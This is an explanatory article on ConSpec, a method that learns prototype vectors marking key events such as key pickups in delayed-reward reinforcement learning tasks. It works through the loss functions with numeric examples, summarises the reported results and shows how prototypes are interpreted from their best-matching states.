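# Learned prototypes as markers of key events in reinforcement learning

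## Reinforcement learning, learned representations and prototypes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards it collects while acting. Its best-known successes use neural networks, which consist of many numbers that nobody can interpret directly. Researchers have built many tools for explaining such programs, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers. One family of tools uses learned prototypes. A prototype is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a kind of situation. Researchers find out which kind by searching recordings of the program for the moments that best match the vector.

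In *Contrastive Retrospection*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained programs in a small grid world with a key, a waiting room and a door. The program has ten time steps to fetch the key, must then wait 85 steps, and then has ten steps to leave through the door, which it can do only with the key. They also used longer versions with up to four keys. Alongside the programs, they trained a small set of prototypes with a method called ConSpec, which the next section describes. The only label they supplied was whether a run had succeeded. In the four-key version, one prototype's best matches were pictures in which the first key had just gone from its place, another's showed the same moment for the second key, and so on.

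A researcher hopes to use such pictures to identify the steps that success depended on, and perhaps what the program has learned about its task, without watching thousands of runs. These inferences can be wrong for several reasons. Every run has a best-matching moment, even if the vector doesn't represent anything. In the pictures just described, the key is gone and the program is outside the key room, so either fact could explain the match. Sun and colleagues also compute the match in a separate network from the one that chooses the actions, so a good match is not yet evidence about the network that chooses them.

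### The vocabulary, by way of the key and the door

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions of the basic terms. The *agent* is the program, and the *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives a *state* and chooses an *action*. In the one-dimensional key-and-door world of *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), the four actions are move left, move right, pick up the key and unlock the door. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. A *reward* is a number the environment returns after an action, and an *episode* is one run from start to end. The agent aims to find a policy that maximizes the average total reward per episode.

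Below, a state is what the agent observes at one time step, and the hidden state is the full condition of the environment, much of which the agent may not see. A picture of the waiting room, for example, may look the same whether or not the agent holds the key, although the two hidden states lead to different endings. *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) removes this problem in its version of the task by adding a channel to each picture that is 1 once the agent has the key and 0 before. A prototype that a researcher compares with single pictures can capture only what a single picture shows.

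*Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) set up the three-phase structure that key-and-door tasks follow. The agent does something useful without any reward, then spends a long stretch on an unrelated activity, then gets a reward that depends on the first phase. Most learning algorithms handle such delays badly, partly because they discount future rewards. They multiply a reward that lies $n$ steps ahead by $\gamma^n$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, which makes learning more stable but makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose an agent picks up the key at step 10 and collects a reward of 10 at step 105, which is 95 steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward is worth about 3.85 at the time of the pickup. With $\gamma = 0.92$, which Sun and colleagues used for one of their two types of agent, it is worth about 0.004.

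*Credit assignment* is the problem of identifying which earlier steps earned a later reward. The standard approach, temporal-difference learning, passes credit back one time step at a time, so credit for the door's reward has to pass through the whole waiting room before any of it reaches the key. Unrelated rewards along the way make the problem harder. In the 2021 version just mentioned, the agent has 15 steps for the key, 90 steps in a field of apples that give rewards at random, and 15 steps for the door. If the apples happen to give little reward, an episode with the key can easily have a lower total than one without it. Hung and colleagues worked out that when the rewards in the middle phase have high variance, the learning signal for the first phase weakens in inverse proportion to that variance.

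Crediting every step of an episode with the final outcome reinforces useless actions that happen to occur in successes and suppresses useful ones that occur in failures, as *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) points out. An agent that fetched the key and then missed the door would learn not to fetch the key. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) instead skips over the middle phase by training a network to estimate how much each state will contribute to some later reward. In a test where the final reward depended on visiting one particular cell, which a randomly moving agent reaches in 0.8 per cent of episodes, the estimate spiked at that cell and stayed near zero elsewhere. The estimate can therefore mark an important moment, but a single number can't show what kind of moment it is.

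Pignatelli and colleagues separate credit assignment from exploration, which must find a first success before there is anything to assign credit for. Any method that learns by comparing successes with failures also needs that first success. They also note that the value of a step depends on what the agent does later, since picking up a key achieves little if the policy never goes on to open the door. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, go further and argue that an action deserves credit only if changing it would have changed the outcome, so co-occurring with success is not enough.

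The problem persists in recent work. In *Look Back* (2026), one comparison method scored 40.3 ± 18.8 per cent over five trials on a key-to-door task, but a steady 82.8 per cent on another task with delayed rewards.

### Encoders, latent space and cosine similarity

A prototype and a state can be compared only if both are vectors of the same length. The *encoder* is the part of a neural network that turns a state into such a vector, and the *latent space* is the space of vectors it produces. In the grid worlds of Sun and colleagues, a state is a picture of 5 × 5 cells with three colour values each, or 75 numbers, and the encoder (with a small further network on top) turns it into a vector of 1,010 numbers. In their 3D rooms, a state has 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 numbers and the resulting vector has 100. Training shapes which states end up near each other in the latent space, but the individual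 numbers in the vectors have no agreed meaning.

"Near" usually means a high *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. For $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$, the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For $a$ and $(4, -3)$, which are at right angles, the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. The value lies between −1 and 1, and, as *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes, rescaling a vector does not change it. Doubling $b$ to $(8, 6)$ still gives 0.96. Distance, where smaller means closer, does depend on length, so the same doubling increases the distance between $a$ and $b$ from 1.4 to 5.4.

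*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) showed that cosine similarity can give arbitrary results for some learned vectors, because training does not fix the scale of the separate coordinates. For example, the vectors $(3, 4)$ and $(4, -3)$ are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. Doubling the first coordinate of each gives $(6, 4)$ and $(8, -3)$, whose similarity is 0.58. A later layer of the network could undo the doubling by halving a weight, leaving the network's output unchanged. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) concludes more generally that cosine similarity depends on the coordinates used to describe the latent space. This matters most when someone takes vectors from a network trained for another purpose and compares them by cosine. When the training itself rewards or penalizes particular cosine values, as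 with the prototypes of Sun and colleagues, such rescaling would change the training loss, so the scale is much less free to vary.

### Contrastive learning

An encoder does not put states into a useful arrangement by itself. *Contrastive learning* is one way of getting it to. *Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) describes the approach as learning by comparing: training pulls together the encodings of things that should count as alike (positive pairs) and pushes apart the encodings of things that should not (negative pairs). A common training loss for one item with encoding $q$, a positive partner $k^+$ and a set of negatives $k^-$ is

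$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k^+/\tau)}{\exp(q \cdot k^+/\tau) + \sum_{k^-} \exp(q \cdot k^-/\tau)}$$

The vectors have length 1, so their dot products are cosine similarities, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With a single negative and $\tau = 0.5$, an encoder that gives the positive pair a similarity of 0.9 and the negative pair 0.1 has a loss of 0.18. Swapping the two values raises the loss to 1.78. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the encoder over many such comparisons.

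The formula doesn't specify which pairs are positive. By convention, a positive pair is often two altered versions of one picture, cropped or recoloured at random, as in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025). *Rethinking Positive Pairs in Contrastive Learning* (2024) argues that positive pairs can be arbitrary, even pictures from different classes, so long as they share something that sets them apart from the negatives. The choice of pairs determines what counts as alike, and the encoder will drop whatever differs within a positive pair.

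Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured how much information an encoder loses about a feature it is trained to ignore. They note that an encoder trained to treat recoloured pictures as alike is a poor basis for telling red cars from yellow ones. In their experiment, they added rotated copies to the positive pairs in a standard contrastive method, then used a simple classifier to predict from the encodings which of four ways a picture was turned. Adding the rotated copies reduced the classifier's accuracy from 61.1 to 43.3 per cent, where guessing would give 25, while accuracy at recognising objects fell only from 81.0 to 79.4 per cent. The loss was therefore fairly specific to rotation, and the encoder still kept some information about it.

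In the key-and-door task, a researcher could treat two states as similar because they are crops of the same image, because they occur a few steps apart, or because both come from successful episodes. Each choice would produce a different latent space, in which a prototype would match different moments. If a prototype's best matches all show a missing key, that is due partly to the agent's experience and partly to which states the researcher treated as similar.

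### What "prototype" means

Psychologists use "prototype" to mean an idealised member of a category. Most people's prototype of a bird is closer to a robin than to a penguin, and need not be any bird they have seen. In machine learning, the word often means a learned vector, a point in latent space whose position is set during training. It can also mean a real example chosen to represent a group, such as one recorded state standing for fifty similar ones.

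Sun and colleagues say they use the word "prototype" in the psychological sense and model the idealised concept with a learned vector. The vector may not match that concept, because training it to distinguish successes from failures moves it to wherever it best separates them, which need not be the middle of a category or resemble a typical case. A learned vector also has no picture of its own, so one has to search for states that match it. Using a real example instead would provide a picture, but one with plenty of detail unrelated to why the example was a good choice.

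Two kinds of prototype recur in work on agents. An *event prototype* is trained to match something that happens in successful episodes but not in failed ones, like the vector that matched the missing key. An *action prototype* is tied to an action and helps explain or produce the agent's choice of that action. ProtoX uses action prototypes, following the image classifier ProtoPNet, whose prototypes are tied to image classes.

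### Bottleneck states and why images defeat them

Researchers were looking for the moments that successes share before deep learning. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, proposed that an agent should search its own episodes for *bottlenecks*. A companion paper, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals* (2001), defines a bottleneck as a region of the agent's observations that it visits often on successful paths but not on unsuccessful ones. The standard example is a doorway between two rooms. When the agent finds a bottleneck, it makes it a subgoal and learns a small policy for getting there. The companion paper also mentions a game in which the agent must find a key to open a door, where "having the key" is the useful subgoal to discover.

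Counting visits to each state does not find the doorway, because the agent spends most of its time wandering inside the rooms. Counting only the first visit in each episode helps. McGovern and Barto preferred a score that multiplies together one factor per episode. For a successful episode, the factor is near 1 if the candidate state, or something close to it, appears anywhere in the episode. For a failed episode, it is near 1 only if nothing close appears. A doorway that only successful episodes pass through therefore gets a high score. The goal would too, because every success ends there, so McGovern and Barto exclude the states around the start and end of each episode. A single failed episode in which the agent took the key and then missed the door can sharply lower the key's score. Any method that contrasts successes with failures faces some version of this problem.

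All this worked in a grid of 21 by 10 cells, where the agent is in the same state whenever it stands in the same cell. McGovern and Barto wrote that it was not obvious how to count visits when the state space is continuous or very large. Their score allows for near misses by using the distance between two observations, but the distance between raw images is a poor guide to whether they show the same event. In one of Sun and colleagues' 3D tasks, the agent has to pick up a flat object that it must later stand on to reach an orange. The object may be a box or a table, in any of six colours, and the agent may see it from different positions. Two frames of that event will almost never agree in all 21,168 numbers, and a frame with a red box may well be closer, number for number, to one with a red ball than to one with a blue table. The bottleneck therefore cannot be defined as a single state or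 as a list of states that anyone could write down. Sun and colleagues keep the comparison between successes and failures but replace the fixed distance with a learned similarity.

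## Learning prototypes from successful and failed episodes

ConSpec (Contrastive Retrospection), which Sun and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2023, is an add-on to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round of training, the agent plays a batch of episodes, usually 16. ConSpec sorts the episodes into successes and failures, compares every state with every prototype, and adds a small reward where a state matches a prototype well. The ordinary algorithm then updates the policy using the task's own rewards plus the added ones, while ConSpec adjusts its prototypes and its encoder. The agent plays the next batch with the updated policy.

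### Sorting and scoring the episodes

ConSpec keeps up to 16 successful and 16 failed episodes in separate stores, where new episodes replace the oldest. The stores hold the original images, so ConSpec can re-encode them as its encoder changes. ConSpec accepts at most two successes from each batch but any number of failures, so a batch of 16 failures replaces the whole failure store, while replacing all 16 successes takes at least eight batches. The stored failures therefore tend to be recent, but some of the successes may come from an older, less effective policy.

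Learning prototypes this way first requires a definition of success. *Contrastive Introspection (ConSpec) to Rapidly Identify Invariant Steps for Success* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same paper, lists three options. Where rewards are rare, a success is any episode that earns one, which in the key-and-door tasks means leaving through the final door. Where rewards are frequent, as in most Atari video games, the highest-scoring episodes in each batch count as successes, and the failures are drawn at random from the rest. Early in training, such a "success" may be only the best of eight poor games. The paper leaves the third option, reaching a specified goal, for future work.

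The definition of success affects what the prototypes come to match. In the version of the key task with a field of apples, apples and the door both raise the total reward, so defining success by total reward could produce a prototype for apple-picking.

To score a state, ConSpec passes it through an encoder and then through a small two-layer network, the projection. The match score of prototype $i$ at step $t$ of episode $e$ is the cosine similarity

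$$s_{i,e,t} = \cos\big(h_i,\; g(z_{e,t})\big)$$

where $h_i$ is the prototype, $z_{e,t}$ the encoded state and $g$ the projection. With $K$ prototypes, an episode of 405 steps gives $K$ rows of 405 scores. (The paper uses $H$ for the number of prototypes and also for the length of a time window.) Sun and colleagues used eight prototypes in most tasks and never more than 20 in the main experiments. One prototype can match any number of different pictures, because the encoder and the projection can map them all to vectors that point the same way.

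In the key tasks, the ConSpec encoder has the same design as the agent's encoder but separate weights, so training one doesn't interfere with training the other. The prototypes can therefore influence the agent only through the extra reward. Sun and colleagues describe separate weights only for the key tasks. Their general algorithm adds ConSpec's loss to the agent's and updates all the weights together.

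### The loss

The training loss has three terms:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\underbrace{\frac{1}{M_S}\sum_{e\in S}\big|1-\max_t s_{i,e,t}\big|}_{\text{success term}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M_F}\sum_{e\in F}\big|\max_t s_{i,e,t}\big|}_{\text{failure term}}\Big] + \underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{e\in S} D_e}_{\text{diversity term}}$$

The two stores, $S$ and $F$, hold $M_S$ and $M_F$ episodes, respectively. The success term measures how far a prototype's best match in each successful episode is from 1, and the failure term measures how far its best match in each failed episode is from 0. The diversity term, with $\alpha = 0.2$, penalizes prototypes that peak at the same moments.

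Suppose there is one prototype and each store holds two episodes of four steps. The best match in each episode is in bold.

| Episode | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success A | 0.1 | **0.8** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Success B | 0.2 | 0.4 | **0.7** | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Failure A | **0.3** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Failure B | 0.1 | **0.5** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

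The success term is (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25 and the failure term is (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.40, so the loss is 0.65 before the diversity term.

Only the bold scores enter this calculation. Training raises the 0.8 and 0.7 and lowers the 0.3 and 0.5. These two terms don't directly correct the scores of the other twelve steps, including the 0.6 at step 4 of Success B. Those scores can still change because all steps share the same encoder and prototype.

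Taking the maximum affects successes and failures differently. In a success, training raises the best match, which usually remains the best, so a prototype tends to settle on one moment. In a failure, training lowers the best match, and another step can then become the best. For example, if the 0.5 in Failure B falls to 0.35, step 3 becomes the best match at 0.4, and training lowers that next. The sum of the two terms reaches zero when every success has at least one step that matches perfectly and the best match in every failure is 0.

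It helps to work out which events can satisfy that. Suppose a prototype scores $x$, somewhere between 0 and 1, on states that show a certain event and 0 on all others. If the event occurs in a fraction $p$ of the stored successes and a fraction $f$ of the stored failures, the success term is $1 - px$ and the failure term is $fx$. Together they come to

$$1 - (p - f)\,x$$

Raising the match score lowers the loss only if the event is more common in successes than in failures. Every episode passes through the waiting room, so $p = f = 1$ and the loss is 1 whatever the score. If every success and a quarter of the failures include taking the key, the loss can fall to 0.25. The loss can fall to 0 for an event that occurs in every success and no failures.

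The loss is also less sensitive to exceptions than McGovern and Barto's bottleneck score, where one failed episode that included the key could sharply lower the key's score. With 16 failures in the store, such an episode adds at most one sixteenth to the loss. However, any event with $p$ well above $f$ gives a low loss, whether or not success depends on it.

### Keeping the prototypes apart

With only the success and failure terms, all eight prototypes could match the first key and do equally well. The diversity term compares the prototypes in pairs. For each successful episode, ConSpec applies a softmax to each prototype's row of scores, turning it into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger weights for higher scores. It then computes the cosine similarity between the two rows of weights in each pair and sums the similarities over all pairs.

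If two prototypes each score 1 at a single step of a four-step episode and 0 at the others, the similarity between their rows is 1 when they peak at the same step and 0.72 when they peak at different steps, so separating them lowers the loss. In an episode of 405 steps, though, the similarity for different steps is 0.993, because a softmax of scores between 0 and 1 is nearly flat over that many steps and the formula as printed has no factor to sharpen it. Moving eight prototypes from one shared step to eight separate ones would reduce the total loss by less than 0.2, while the success and failure terms start at about 1 for each prototype that matches nothing. Sun and colleagues say they used the softmax to make the rows sparse and that any equivalent method would work equally well. They did find different prototypes for different keys in the four-key task, so a weak pressure to separate may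 have been enough there.

The version of the method used for the video game Montezuma's Revenge replaces the pairwise comparison with one that spreads the matches of all 20 prototypes as evenly as possible over the episode. This also encourages variety, but it favours a uniform spread even if the game has fewer than 20 separate events worth matching.

### Turning matches into rewards

ConSpec uses the match scores to compute an intrinsic reward. It first sets every score that does not exceed 0.6 to zero. For each prototype, it then looks at a window of seven steps, made up of the step in question, the three before it and the three after it. The step earns a reward only if its score is the highest of the seven:

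$$\tilde r_t = \lambda R \sum_{i=1}^{K} \hat s_{i,t}\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\hat s_{i,t} = \max(\hat s_{i,t-3},\dots,\hat s_{i,t+3})\big]$$

Here $\hat s$ is the score after the cut-off, $R$ is the typical size of the task's own reward, $\lambda$ is a constant, and the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the scores around a key pickup are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Three pass the cut-off, but only the highest, 0.9, produces a reward. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $R = 10$, that reward is 1.8. ConSpec computes these rewards after the episode ends, because the window extends three steps into the future.

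The reward arrives around the time of the pickup, so the long wait for the door does not weaken it. Its exact size seems to matter little. Sun and colleagues found little change in learning between $\lambda = 0.2$ and 0.5 on the four-key task, their 3D task and Montezuma's Revenge, with five runs each.

Extra rewards can also teach the wrong thing. If an agent could trigger a match worth 1.8 six times over, it would earn more than the door pays, and the best policy might be to go back and forth near the key. Sun and colleagues therefore also tested another formula:

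$$\tilde r_t = \lambda R \sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(\gamma\,\hat s_{i,t} - \hat s_{i,t-1}\big)$$

The potential-based version of the bonus rewards the agent for arriving at a matching state and penalizes it for leaving. For example, ignoring the constant $\lambda R$, if the score is 0.9 at one step and 0 before and after, an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ gains 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 on arrival. It loses 0.9 one step later, which discounting reduces to 0.891, so the visit adds nothing to the agent's total, however often it happens. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged. The proof does not establish how quickly an agent will find that policy, which has to be tested by experiment, and ConSpec did learn the multi-key tasks with this version too. Most of the published results use the seven-step formula, which has no such guarantee.

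### Freezing the examples

A prototype can stop marking its event because the agent has learned from it. Suppose the agent now takes the first key in almost every episode of the four-key task but often misses the third. Its recent failures then also include taking the first key. In the expression above, $f$ rises towards $p$, and the success and failure terms no longer keep the prototype on the first key. A step that still occurs only in successes, such as leaving through the last door, would give a lower loss, so the prototype may drift towards it. The agent would then no longer get the extra reward for taking the first key.

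To prevent this, ConSpec gives each prototype its own pair of stores and freezes them once the prototype separates successes from failures well enough. For at least 25 updates in a row, the average best match in the successes must exceed 0.6 and be more than 0.6 above the average in the failures. The prototype in the table above would not qualify, since its averages of 0.75 and 0.40 differ by only 0.35. The frozen stores accept no new episodes, but ConSpec keeps training the prototype on the old ones. The prototype therefore represents a difference between successes and failures from an earlier stage of training, when the agent still regularly failed to take that step.

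When Sun and colleagues switched freezing off, the agent learned the multi-key task just as well, which surprised them. They kept the mechanism in case other tasks need it. Their comparison plots the agent's reward, so it does not rule out that the prototypes drifted. An agent that has already learned to take the first key may keep taking it after the prototype for that key has moved elsewhere. This drift would do the agent little harm, but it could mislead a researcher who reads the prototypes at the end of training.

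The prototypes seem to need to change during training. In another test, Sun and colleagues put a stop-gradient on them, which prevents the loss from updating them, and the agent could not solve the four-key task. They do not explain the result, which is a little puzzling because the encoder and the projection could in principle learn to move the right states towards fixed vectors.

### The two main tasks

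The multi-key-to-door tasks extend the one-key task to two, three or four keys, with a waiting room after each. An episode lasts 105 steps with one key and 405 with four. (In the 2022 version the waits between keys were shorter, and the four-key task took 245 steps.) The agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through the final door and nothing before that, and it can't get there if it has missed a key.

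OrangeTree is the 3D task in which the agent must stand on a box or table to reach an orange. Each episode lasts 65 steps. For the first 15, the agent is in a room with a flat object and a round or spiky one, such as a ball or a jack, and can pick up one of them. Only the flat object is stable enough to stand on. The agent then spends 40 steps in a waiting room where nothing happens, and has the last ten steps to reach the orange, which gives a reward of 10.

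The grid tasks test whether a method can find several separate events. OrangeTree has one decisive early choice, but it can look different in every episode.

### How well agents learned with ConSpec

Sun and colleagues mostly combined ConSpec with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the key tasks, they compared ConSpec with four other methods. Three deal with delayed rewards: Hung and colleagues' value transport, Raposo and colleagues' Synthetic Returns, and RUDDER, which redistributes a late reward over earlier steps. The fourth, random network distillation, gives an agent bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states.

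All four could solve the task with one key, but their performance collapsed as the number of keys grew. PPO with ConSpec learned the tasks with two, three and four keys. Its training time was roughly constant across these tasks after Sun and colleagues subtracted the time spent on exploration. Without that subtraction, training time would grow with each added key, because the first complete success takes longer to reach.

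They attribute ConSpec's advantage to working backwards from successes, whereas a method that predicts reward must learn how combinations of steps lead to success. Learning these combinations is especially hard in another set of tasks they tried, where the agent can pick up a later key without having the earlier ones. With four keys, there are 16 combinations of held and missing keys, and only one leads to success. Because the agent picked up every key in every success, each ConSpec prototype can find its key independently of the others. ConSpec solved these tasks too, and the comparison methods failed again. However, the argument depends on having failures to compare with, because every success also contains the waiting rooms.

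The number of prototypes made little difference. In the four-key task, ConSpec learned about equally well with 6, 8, 12 or 16 prototypes, and even three were often enough. In the one-key task, raising the number from 8 to 40 had no effect. Sun and colleagues suggest that rewarding any of the important steps helps. An agent's success therefore doesn't prove that every step it needs has a prototype.

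In OrangeTree, PPO with ConSpec came close to the maximum reward of 10. Neither PPO alone nor PPO with Synthetic Returns solved the task. Adding CURL, a contrastive method that learns to treat altered copies of one picture as alike, did not help either. This fits the previous section's point about positive pairs. CURL can learn that a cropped picture of a red box still shows the same scene, but nothing in its training would group a red box with a blue table. ConSpec can learn to group them because both appear in successful episodes.

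The comparisons seem reasonably fair. The original Synthetic Returns could not solve OrangeTree or the multi-key tasks in the time allowed, so Sun and colleagues used a version with one component changed, which did better on both. They also searched for the best weight for its loss. Still, the same team chose the tasks, built ConSpec and ran every comparison. The curves for these tasks show the median and quartiles of ten runs, so one or two failed runs would not be visible.

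Sun and colleagues then took an agent trained on flat objects in six other colours and tested it in a version of OrangeTree with a black box or table. The agent solved the task without further training, and one of the prototypes also matched the pickup of black objects. The policy itself must have generalized to black objects, perhaps because ConSpec had helped to shape an encoder that it shared with the policy. Sun and colleagues credit the prototype for the agent's success, but an intrinsic reward can influence a policy only through training, and the agent was not trained on black objects.

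A second change shows the difference between the prototypes and the policy more clearly. Sun and colleagues moved the task from a room with grey walls and a blue floor to one with pink walls and a green floor. The prototypes still matched the pickup of flat objects, but the policy did not work at first. It needed up to 20 further updates, with ConSpec held fixed, before it did well.

### Video games and simulated bodies

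PPO can learn many Atari games by itself, and in those games ConSpec neither helped nor hurt, with either reward formula. Sun and colleagues also tested delayed-reward versions of Pong, Bowling and AirRaid, which PPO alone could not solve. Adding ConSpec greatly improved its scores in all three. In the Atari experiments of the 2022 version, the first two terms of the loss used the average of each prototype's 20 best matches in an episode instead of only the best one, so a prototype there stands less clearly for a single moment.

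In the game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are so rare that PPO usually scores nothing. With ConSpec, PPO made some progress, which Sun and colleagues plot on a scale that ends at 400 points. Their conference poster emphasizes that two chance successes were enough for the agent to start learning. Decision Transformers, which learn to imitate recorded episodes, scored nothing even with 36. Sun and colleagues suspect that ConSpec gains most from having many failures, which are easy to collect.

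These results need a few qualifications. ConSpec replayed one of the stored successes to the agent in every round of training. Sun and colleagues based the main curve on ten runs, leaving out four others that a software error had stopped early. Exploration methods such as random network distillation could already handle the game, so the result is interesting for how few successes ConSpec needed. ConSpec's encoder for this game also included a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, so a match score could reflect an earlier event that is no longer on the screen.

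The last experiments used three simulated bodies that learn to move, Hopper, Walker and Half Cheetah, again with delayed rewards. ConSpec improved PPO's results on all three, although running has no obvious step comparable to picking up a key. Here ConSpec started with three prototypes and added another only when the existing ones already separated successes from failures.

### Work since 2023

As of December 2026, no later paper appears to have reused ConSpec or tested it independently, so the evidence for how well it learns still dates from 2023. Researchers still use key-and-door tasks, as in *Look Back*. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025), by two of ConSpec's developers, uses a version with several agents. Each agent has its own door, but there is only one key, and the group gets its larger reward only if each agent drops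 the key for the others after using it. The others can't see it do this. Correcting the way the agents learn from rewards made success more reliable. Assigning credit across several agents is a different problem from assigning it over time, and Pignatelli and colleagues leave the multi-agent problem out of their survey for that reason.

In robotics, *WorldGuide* (2026) trains a model to predict how a robot's surroundings will change, then uses a contrastive loss to separate successes from failures in the model's latent space. To test the effect, the paper trains a simple classifier to give each episode a failure score and measures how often a failed episode scores higher than a successful one, where guessing would give 0.5. Contrastive training raised this figure from 0.81 to 0.87 for whole episodes, and from 0.75 to 0.85 for short stretches close to a failure. For stretches early in the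 episode, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. In the key task and in OrangeTree, the agent makes the choice that matters during this early stretch.

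## Finding the states that best match a prototype

A researcher can find out what a trained prototype stands for by looking at the recorded states that match it best. Sun and colleagues did this for the four-key task and for OrangeTree. Their pictures of those states are the main evidence that ConSpec's prototypes correspond to events a person would recognise.

### The procedure

1. Collect a set of episodes and keep every state as an image.
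2. Pass each state through the encoder and the projection.
3. Compute each state's match score with each prototype, which gives one row of scores per prototype and episode.
4. Find the highest score in each row and take the state at that step.
5. Put one prototype's best-matching states side by side, one from each episode.
6. Look for something the pictures share, and name the prototype after it.

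A computer can do everything except the naming. The table below gives invented scores for a two-key task, shortened to eight steps. The agent takes both keys in Episodes A and B and neither in Episode C. The highest score in each row is in bold.

| Prototype | Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | 0.1 | 0.3 | **0.9** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
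| P | B | 0.2 | **0.8** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| P | C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.3** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Q | A | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | **0.8** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Q | B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.9** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Q | C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.4** | 0.2 |

For Prototype P, the procedure returns step 3 of Episode A, step 2 of Episode B and step 4 of Episode C. Suppose the pictures from A and B show the first key gone from its place, while the picture from C shows the agent beside a wall and the key still in place. The procedure returns the state from C even though its score is only 0.3. Someone who sees the pictures without their scores may look for a feature that all three share and will probably find one.

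Printing the scores under the pictures helps, as does showing only states that score above a cut-off. With the cut-off of 0.6 that ConSpec uses for its intrinsic reward, Episode C has no picture for either prototype, which is correct because the agent did not take a key.

In episode B, prototype P scores 0.8 at step 2 and 0.7 at step 7, but the procedure shows only step 2. ConSpec's seven-step reward formula would give a bonus at both steps, because each has the highest score in its own window. An agent can therefore earn a bonus at a state the procedure does not show.

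### Choices that change the pictures

The choice of episodes probably matters most. If a researcher collects only successes from the two-key task, the agent always takes both keys, so the pictures can't show how often Prototype P scores high when the agent takes no key. A fully trained agent also follows much the same route every time, so the same events keep appearing together in the pictures. In episodes from a weaker agent, or from one that moves at random, some of these events occur separately.

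A researcher can also select episodes by score and then count how they ended. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) did this in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* with OpenVLA, a neural network that controls a robot arm from camera pictures and a written instruction. They trained a sparse autoencoder instead of using prototypes. This second network rewrites OpenVLA's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. A feature has an activation at every step, much as a prototype has a match score, so finding out what a feature stands for is nearly the same problem.

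Rogers and colleagues scored each episode by a feature's highest average activation over any 40 consecutive steps, and took the 30 episodes with the highest scores. For one feature, 28 of the 30 were successes, and for another, 29 were failures. The robot succeeded in 51.6 per cent of all episodes, so both counts are far from what chance would give. But the tasks differ a lot in difficulty. The robot put two moka pots on a stove in only 12 per cent of attempts, so a feature that only responded to that task would look like a sign of failure. The feature with 29 failures had high-scoring episodes in four different tasks, which makes this explanation less likely.

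A cut-off removes false matches, but its level also affects how alike the remaining ones look. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) note that a sparse autoencoder feature's strong activations occur on a few frames that look alike, while its weak ones occur on many kinds of frames. A high cut-off therefore gives a clear theme but hides most of what the feature responds to. They try several levels and include the chosen level in the feature's name, so that "gripper near the bowl" applies only above a stated activation.

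Taking one state per episode ignores second peaks, but taking the highest scores regardless of episode is worse. In the table, the four highest scores for Prototype P are two from consecutive steps in Episode A and two from Episode B. In a real recording, where neighbouring frames look almost identical, a single episode could fill the whole display. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only one state per prototype, the nearest encoded state from the agent's own episodes. Each prototype then comes with a picture of something that really happened, but one picture doesn't show which of its many details matter.

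When there are too many matches to look at one by one, a researcher can average them. In a grid world the cells line up, so an average over the 100 best-matching states would show how often each cell held a key. In a 3D room the same average would be a blur. An average can also mislead in a grid world. If half the matches lack the first key and the other half lack the second, the average shows two faint keys, even though none of the matches contains both.

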